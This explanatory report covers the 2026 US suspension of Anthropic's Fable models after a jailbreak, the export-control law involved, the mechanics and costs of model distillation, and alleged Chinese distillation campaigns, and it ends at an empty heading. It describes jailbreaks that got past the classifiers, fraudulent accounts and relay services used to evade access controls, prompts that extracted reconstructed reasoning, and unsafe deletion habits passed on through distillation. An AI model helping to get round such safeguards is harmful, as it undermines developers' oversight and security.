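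Another reason may have been that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the issue.

Anthropic answered the government's concerns with tests of other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. It also says that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

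These results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, but they have some outside support. A group of security experts made a similar point in an open letter, summarised in Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, and a researcher who saw the underlying work thought it was defensive research rather than a jailbreak. However, Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't mention the exploit code until 30 June.

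The tests also don't show what else the technique might have unlocked. If Amazon's researchers asked Fable only for things Kimi could do, Kimi would match their results no matter how dangerous the gap in the safeguards was. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders have to rely mostly on its word.

Hoefer identifies a policy disagreement underlying the factual dispute. A government could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new, in which case Anthropic's tests matter a great deal. Or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second approach is easier to administer, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do, and it reduces the risk of acting too late. But it could apply to almost every frontier model. The government reportedly had no plans for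 similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which is hard to reconcile with that approach.

Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

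### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use the model again. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

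The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the department could vet a list of about 100 organisations but not the general public.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the White House had promised a voluntary system in which no developer would need such approval.

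In exchange, Anthropic made Fable more restrictive by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. The new classifier blocks more ordinary coding and debugging. If programmers at one firm send 100,000 harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5 percent of them (an invented rate), they will face 500 more interruptions daily. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export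 control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. They can test both the models and their safeguards before release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let officials test its new safeguards, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
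- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and contribute computing power.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and testing standard.

Some of the commitments were not new, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. The company presents them as its own proposals, but it negotiated while the Commerce Department was deciding whether Anthropic could sell its best model. There are no stated penalties for breaking the commitments, but the department could send another letter if it thought Anthropic had done so.

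Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. The four proposed criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. A common scale would make another dispute like this less likely. But the first criterion favours Anthropic's side of the June argument, because a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do what it enables. A government that worries about dangerous abilities wherever they appear might not accept that criterion.

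### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The department's legal case was partly plausible but probably did not support an order this broad. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

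Lawyers disagree about what Anthropic would have been exporting. The model's weights are the easiest part to describe as controlled technology, but customers never receive them. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the safeguards.

The model's answers reach users abroad. Under the export rules, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building controlled hacking software might qualify, but help with a job application would not. The department restricted the models as a whole and, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), did not identify which controlled items they could help produce.

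To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department therefore had to treat access to the model as an export. But in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the agency's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt about existing law.

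The government's best reply is that access may transfer technology after all if a foreign company can distil the model, copying some of Fable's abilities by asking it enough questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the program a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover giving that program to a foreign national in the United States. The same reasoning would seem to exempt giving access to a user who only might distil a model.

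The order also covered far more people than the intelligence provision describes, requiring the same licence for a Canadian nurse as for a Chinese military officer. The government could reasonably argue, as a matter of policy, that banning only suspicious countries would be pointless when grey-market relays already hide users' locations, but that doesn't establish that Congress authorised a worldwide ban.

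In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had completed the review by other agencies and the public notice that the law requires for emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said they did not have to.

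Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made most of what Legion had asked the court for unnecessary. Anthropic had complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

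### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Because Anthropic controlled every copy of Fable, it could easily repair the model as well as withdraw it. Once the company had trained its new classifier, it could apply the classifier to every user at once.

No such order could have reached the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded, and an American open-weight model would be only slightly easier to control. The Commerce Department could try to stop Meta from hosting Muse Spark Open or publishing a new version, but it could not recall the copies already on other people's computers. Meta would also have a stronger legal defence, because the export rules exempt published software. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been able to use that exemption too. However, the exemption fits downloadable weights much better than a model whose weights have never left its developer's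 control.

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the shutdown did little to keep the abilities in Amazon's report from adversaries, who could have used Kimi instead. It did keep them from using any further abilities Fable had, which would have mattered if someone had found a broader jailbreak. American security teams also lost access to the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading.

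Officials who want to restrict an open-weight model have to act before its release, when they know least about how people will use it. They can wait longer with a hosted model because they can still stop access. Hoefer points out that a government cannot undo the export of an ability that has already spread. This is a good reason to act early, but it applies much more strongly to published weights than to Fable. Still, cutting off a hosted model can't undo an attack or recover answers that a rival has already collected.

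China has proposed nearly the opposite of Lutnick's approach. Its draft rules of October 2026 would restrict exports of some advanced model technology but exempt certain services offered through an API, website or app (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A developer might therefore need permission to publish its weights abroad but not to let foreign customers use the model through an API.

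### Use of the power since July

No second export order against an AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026, but one could exist, because "is informed" letters are confidential. The public learned of the first order because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

The department may not need to send many more. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview that summer after only a request from the government. The process is still formally voluntary, but a developer that declines has to consider the risk of a shutdown like Fable 5's.

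Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule on remote access to computing power that BIS issued in November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Because it controls the shipment of hardware, it does not depend on treating remote use as an export, which is the weakest part of the case against Fable. The rule also formally deletes a control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced and the Trump administration never enforced. The department has not replaced that control with a general rule on when a model needs a licence, so it could still impose the requirement on one company by letter.

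## How distillation copies a model through its own interface

Distillation trains a student model by adjusting its weights until its answers resemble those of a teacher model. Developers often use it on their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. A company can also copy some of the abilities of a rival's model by training on its outputs, without access to its weights. How well this works depends partly on how much the teacher's interface reveals.

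### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match all of the teacher's probabilities, and not just its top choice. They worked on images and speech, but the same formula applies to words:

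pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the teacher's score for word i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and exp is the exponential function. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all the words, written Σⱼ, makes the probabilities sum to 1. T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more equal.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a" and the vocabulary has only three words. The teacher scores them 4, 2 and 0. The student, which is worse at predicting the next word, scores them 2, 0 and 1.

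| Word | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| mug | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.186 |
| shoe | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.307 |

The teacher's probabilities show that "mug" is a much more sensible alternative than "shoe". At T = 1 both probabilities are small and have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both the teacher and the student to give such differences more effect.

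The student's error is S = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ is the student's probability for word i at the same temperature and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, S is 0.97 and would fall to its minimum of 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training reduces S by raising the student's scores for "cup" and "mug" and lowering its score for "shoe".

If the trainer also knows the correct word, the full loss is:

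L = (1 − w) × T² × S + w × H

H is −ln of the probability the student assigns to the correct word at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues kept its weight, w, small. A higher temperature shrinks the adjustments that come from S by a factor of roughly T², so multiplying S by T² restores its balance with H. If "cup" is correct and w is 0.1, L is 3.53.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned from the probabilities that the large one assigned to each digit, it made only 74. In a second experiment, the small network's training images included no 3s. After a correction for its overall bias against the answer "3", it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

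### What a closed interface leaves out

Most frontier models don't reveal these scores, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A customer usually gets only the words that the model picked. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical situation for anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude, and the standard response is to train the student to make the teacher's answers likely:

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

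Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, in this case the teacher's.

In the tea example, the teacher would write "cup" 87 percent of the time. A student that trains on that answer raises its score for "cup" and lowers its scores for both "mug" and "shoe", as if they were equally wrong. If the buyer kept asking, it would see "mug" about once in nine answers and "shoe" about once in 63, and with enough samples the student would learn the teacher's ordinary probabilities. Training on text loses information mainly because the buyer would have to pay for all those samples, and a real answer may have thousands of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of many thousands.

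### What companies use a teacher for

The simplest data to buy from a model is a set of finished answers. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, are usually more valuable because they show the student model how to get there. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks data without these traces would be very hard to train on. Many closed developers therefore hide the traces.

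To train an agent, a company needs records of tool use, which contain the teacher's commands and the computer's responses. These records have an extra weakness because they may not show what would happen if the student took a different action from the teacher (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026). If the teacher opened one file and the student opens another, the record may not include the second file's contents for the student to learn from.

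A teacher can also prepare data without supplying the answers, for example by writing questions, rating their difficulty or removing bad examples. It can also grade the student's attempts.

Lambert believes distillation matters most in supervised fine-tuning and in midtraining, a stage shortly before it, where companies use about a million prompts with good answers. He doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest closed models as graders in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. He says such grading is messy, gives only a small improvement and costs too much.

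### Teaching the student on its own attempts

During training, a student that learns only from the teacher's text always continues from words the teacher wrote, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue from its own words. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token.

If the trainer has both models' probabilities, it can score every token the student writes. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the score ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability). At T = 1, our student gets −2.7 if it writes "shoe", while "cup" or "mug" would get +0.26. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole attempt, so the student learns much less from each attempt.

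This method does not work through most closed APIs, because they do not return the teacher's probabilities for text that it did not write. Ma and colleagues also tested a version that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, which requires even more of this information. The comparison is also difficult unless both models divide text into the same tokens.

In on-policy distillation, most developers use their own models as teachers. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek (for DeepSeek-V4), Xiaomi (for MiMo-V2-Flash) and Nvidia (for Nemotron 3 Ultra) all used it to combine specialist versions of one model, each trained in a field such as maths or coding. So when a Chinese developer reports using distillation, the teacher may have been its own model rather than Claude or GPT.

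A company that can buy only a teacher model's text needs a substitute for its probabilities. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists three: the teacher can score the student's attempts in words, the trainer can turn the teacher's answers into a marking scheme for each prompt, or a separate model can learn to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) uses the third method, with a separate model called a discriminator. The student earns a higher reward when the discriminator rates its answer as more like the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps training as the student improves. The company pays for the teacher's answers only once, however many attempts the student makes.

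### From prompts to a finished student

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) documented a complete distillation pipeline and tested its steps in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. Most of these trained the same student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 examples and changed one step at a time. The teachers were open-weight models, but the student learned only from their text, so a company could follow the same steps with any API that returned reasoning traces.

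They began by comparing 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science, and found that one or two good sources worked better than a wide mixture. Using the best two coding sources instead of the top 16 raised the average score from 36.4 to 41.3.

Next they filtered the questions. For coding, they used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, to rate difficulty and kept the hardest questions. For maths and science, they kept the questions that got the longest answers from another small OpenAI model. These filters improved results by about 4 to 6 points over choosing questions at random.

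They then removed duplicate questions in maths and science and collected 16 answers to each remaining question. Asking the same question repeatedly was about as useful as finding new questions, and much easier. They also tried to remove wrong or badly written answers, but no filter did clearly better than keeping everything, perhaps because a trace that ends in the wrong answer can still contain a lot of sound reasoning.

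The final dataset had 850,000 examples in maths, 250,000 in coding and 100,000 in science. Each question had 16 answers, so the 1.2 million examples came from only about 75,000 questions. The researchers fine-tuned the student on this set to produce OpenThinker3-7B, which averaged 55.3 over 12 tests, compared with 24.0 for the student before fine-tuning.

A company would need more than one round of fine-tuning to build a competitive product. Lambert describes the first round as the start of a long process that includes generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning.

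### What the answers cost

The teacher's answers are cheap compared with almost everything else a frontier developer buys. Assuming 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges produce 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000. The table varies both assumptions and includes the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2.

| Tokens per answer | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at $40 per million |
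|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $480,000 | $1.28 million |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million | $6.4 million |
| 30,000 | 480 billion | $7.2 million | $19.2 million |

Long reasoning traces account for most of the difference between the rows. A company can also reduce the cost by buying fewer answers. A set the size of OpenThoughts, with an assumed 10,000 tokens per answer, would cost $480,000 even at the higher price.

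The table leaves out the tokens the buyer sends to the model, which matter most for tool use. An agent typically resends the whole record of its work at each step. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the buyer sends about 1.275 million tokens in total. At $8 per million, that is $10.20 per task, before any discount for repeated text. The 16 million exchanges would make up 320,000 such tasks, and their input alone would cost about $3.3 million.

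The alternative is to pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI developer Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that American developers do this, and that it is also a form of distillation. He thinks Chinese developers could hire experts too, but that models are much cheaper. If an expert charged $50 for each worked solution (an invented price), 1.2 million solutions would cost $60 million.

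Whether closed models cost too much to use as graders, as Lambert claims, depends on the scale of the training. The maths training in Ma and colleagues' experiment used about 175,000 attempts of at most 32,768 tokens each. At $8 per million tokens, a closed model could read all of them for at most about $46,000. A small company could afford that, but a frontier developer would make far more attempts, and grading them might be too expensive. Lambert also doubts how much the grading would help, which is harder to calculate.

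### How much students gain

The agent distillation survey recommends reporting the share of the score gap between student and teacher that training closes. If the student scores 40 before training and 50 after, and the teacher scores 60, training has closed half the gap. The survey warns that this share is unreliable when the initial gap is small.

Ye and colleagues at Microsoft ran one of the few direct tests of distillation from a closed teacher. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 ordinary chat prompts and trained five small open-weight models on them. GPT-4o scored the students on 500 new prompts. Plain training on the answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48.7 to 49.2, closing about a sixth of the gap to the teacher's 51.7. Llama-3.2-3B started lower and closed nearly half of its gap. On other collections of prompts the gains were often close to zero, and one student, Qwen2.5-14B,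 fell from 49.1 to 48.2.

The discriminator helped more, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score to 50.8 and closing about 70 percent of its gap with the teacher. Qwen2.5-14B reached 52.1, slightly above the teacher, but it had started at 50.0 and had very little to gain on this test, so the result doesn't show that it had become as capable as GPT-5-Chat. Another AI model judged the answers and may have rewarded them for sounding like the teacher's.

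Reasoning traces can produce much larger gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a test of school maths problems, the student scored below 1 percent before training, 3.4 percent when trained only on questions and final answers, and between 52 and 55 percent when trained on the traces. On harder maths problems, it scored 11.3 percent with final answers alone and between 12.1 and 16.3 percent with traces. The gain on school maths was probably so large because the traces taught the student to work step by step, which it had hardly been attempting before.

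Ma and colleagues compared learning from text with learning from probabilities. They turned a 30-billion-weight Qwen model into three specialist teachers, for maths, following instructions and software engineering. A student that imitated the teachers' text closed 82 percent of the gap with them on average, while one that learned from the probabilities they assigned to its own attempts closed 94 percent. The difference was largest in software engineering, where learning from text closed 65 percent of the gap and learning from probabilities closed 95 percent. These teachers and students started from the same model, so a company copying a rival's model should expect to do worse.

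*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar advantage on long tasks in which a student model could consult a stronger model that returned only text. The student scored 55.4 when it imitated the advice and 59.8 when it used the advice to correct its own attempts. Someone copying a model through an API alone can therefore recover some of the benefit of the missing probabilities, though the training is more complicated.

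### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 is the stronger model. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on a test of graduate-level science and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance exams. But QwQ's students scored higher on average than R1's, by 1.9 points when the researchers varied the teacher for coding and by 2.6 points when they varied it for maths.

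In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely. They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 maths problems, trained five students on each teacher's solutions, and repeated the procedure three times. The table gives average scores on four maths tests for some of the teachers and two of the students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B after training | Qwen-2.5-3B after training |
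|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 34.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 30.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 17 points higher than Magistral-Small but was a worse teacher for all five student models. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar styles of reasoning are harder for students to learn. This may partly explain the result, because GPT-OSS reasons very differently from Qwen and Llama models.

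A solution can also be too familiar, because a student learns little from text it would have written anyway. Yang and colleagues measure the balance by dividing a token's rank in the student's list of likely tokens by its surprisal, which is −ln of its probability. If the student gives a token a 10 percent chance and ranks it second, the ratio is 2 / 2.3, or about 0.9, and a ratio this low suggests the token is useful to learn from. A token with a 90 percent chance that ranks first gets 9.5, because the student was already likely to write it. A token with a 0.01 percent chance that ranks 500th gets 54, because it is too far from anything the student would write. For a whole solution, the researchers divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals. Teachers whose solutions had lower ratios generally produced better students, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value.

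A company that buys answers from a closed model can apply the same idea by choosing which ones to train on. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), researchers took several correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions to each problem and trained the student model on the one to which the student assigned the highest probability. This raised scores by about 4 points on average. Yang and colleagues consider favouring familiar solutions a flawed rule, but it may work well enough when all the candidates come from one strong teacher.

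A mismatched teacher can do more damage when the student learns from probabilities. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and stronger model from the same family. The student's score on the 2026 AIME, a maths competition, fell from 54.5 percent before distillation to 51.6 percent, whereas the original teacher had raised it to 65.3 percent. In the version that compares the 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1 percent. So even if OpenAI or Anthropic sold its models' probabilities, a rival could not simply train its own model on them.

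The student's size also limits how much it can learn from the teacher. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used a teacher that made between 3 and 85 model calls to solve a problem. More calls usually improved the teacher but not the student. A student with 1.7 billion weights never caught up with the teacher, however the researchers trained it, but one with 4 billion weights overtook the teacher.

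A rival may therefore have less use for the newest closed model than its test scores suggest. Lambert notes that open research projects have struggled to replace their older teachers with the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that few would expect. If that teacher is open-weight, the student's developer can also use its token probabilities and doesn't need a closed API.

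### What does not transfer well

Students pick up a teacher's style much more easily than its knowledge, so they can learn to write confidently about things they don't know. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion weights on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight student scored 15, down from 20 before this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

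The same researchers did much better with a narrow goal. When they trained the student on about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the factual test, its score rose to 27. They concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset, and that a better starting model would help more. Their students were weak by today's standards and did not learn from long reasoning traces, so the study is little evidence of how well distillation can now teach maths or coding.

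Its finding about knowledge has held up better. OpenThinker3-7B improved from 8 to 53 percent on the 2025 AIME, but it scored 10.2 on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many academic subjects, compared with 12.7 for the model it started from. A million worked solutions in maths, coding and science can change how a small model reasons, but they contain only a tiny part of the text a large model was trained on.

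Distillation also doesn't give a rival the tools it needs for further progress. Beren argues that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. That requires varied practice tasks and reliable automatic graders, which a developer can't get by asking Claude questions. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason this way without example traces, though less efficiently. Beren's company distils from other models, so he has some interest in playing down distillation's importance, but also practical experience of it.

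Students can also inherit faults unintentionally. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents that learned from teachers with an unsafe habit, such as a preference for deleting things. In one experiment, 8-billion-parameter students chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the baseline. Three runs of the same training gave results from 8.8 to 59.8 percent, so a developer that tested only one student could badly misjudge the risk.

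## What the reported distillation campaigns took and how much it helped

Experiments show that a student model can gain a lot from a teacher model that the student's developer doesn't control, but they can't measure how much Chinese developers copied from American models or how much their own models improved as a result. Almost all the evidence on those two questions comes from the American developers and the US government.

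### The accusations

DeepSeek was the first to attract suspicion. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of tricking OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning traces.

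On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a letter to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. It said DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a passage in which OpenAI said Chinese developers had gone beyond collecting reasoning traces and were also using American models to generate training data, clean it and rank answers. On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, but did not name the developer responsible.

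Anthropic gave much more detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic made another accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, this time against operators affiliated with Alibaba. They allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts for a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

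| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

In some requests, DeepSeek got around hidden reasoning by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning that led there. The result is a plausible explanation that may differ from the steps Claude actually took, but a student model can still learn from it. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

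On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a longer advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds StepFun and Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.AI) to the four companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

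The advisory also claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that StepFun used several Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

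If the claim about K3 is true, Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days from 9 June and again from 1 July, and K3 was already in use in the United States by early September. Moonshot so had at most about 13 weeks to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and release K3, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two of those weeks. That is long enough to affect the later stages of training but probably not the months of training that come first.

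### Why it is hard to know who was asking

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer has to use it through somebody else. This is usually a transfer station, which sends the developer's request from its own account and passes back the answer. Anthropic sees the station's account and perhaps the address of a server in Singapore. It found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with ordinary requests from other customers.

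Legitimate resellers can hide a customer too. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their requests or Claude's answers with Anthropic. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter can send requests under their own credentials and split them among several hosts, so that no host sees the whole campaign. Buying conversation logs from other users is even harder to detect, because the developer sees only a real customer's conversation and the sale happens elsewhere.

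Judging by the Alibaba figures, each account could have looked ordinary. If 25,000 accounts shared 28.8 million exchanges evenly over 45 days, each sent about 26 requests a day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. (The accounts in use at any moment were probably busier, since operators replace the ones that Anthropic bans.) Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of them.

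Such a pattern may reveal distillation without revealing which company is behind it. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February through internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, the technical information sent with a request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

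If accurate, this is good evidence that people at those companies used Claude. It is weaker evidence for the totals, because Anthropic still had to decide which requests in a mixed stream came from which customer. According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That would break Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax trained a model on the results. Anthropic's post doesn't make clear whether its 13 million exchanges include such work.

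Anthropic also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. CNAS treats this as a sign of a sophisticated operation, but ordinary customers also switch quickly when a better model comes out, so the speed alone is weak evidence. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, which is more persuasive.

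### What outsiders can check

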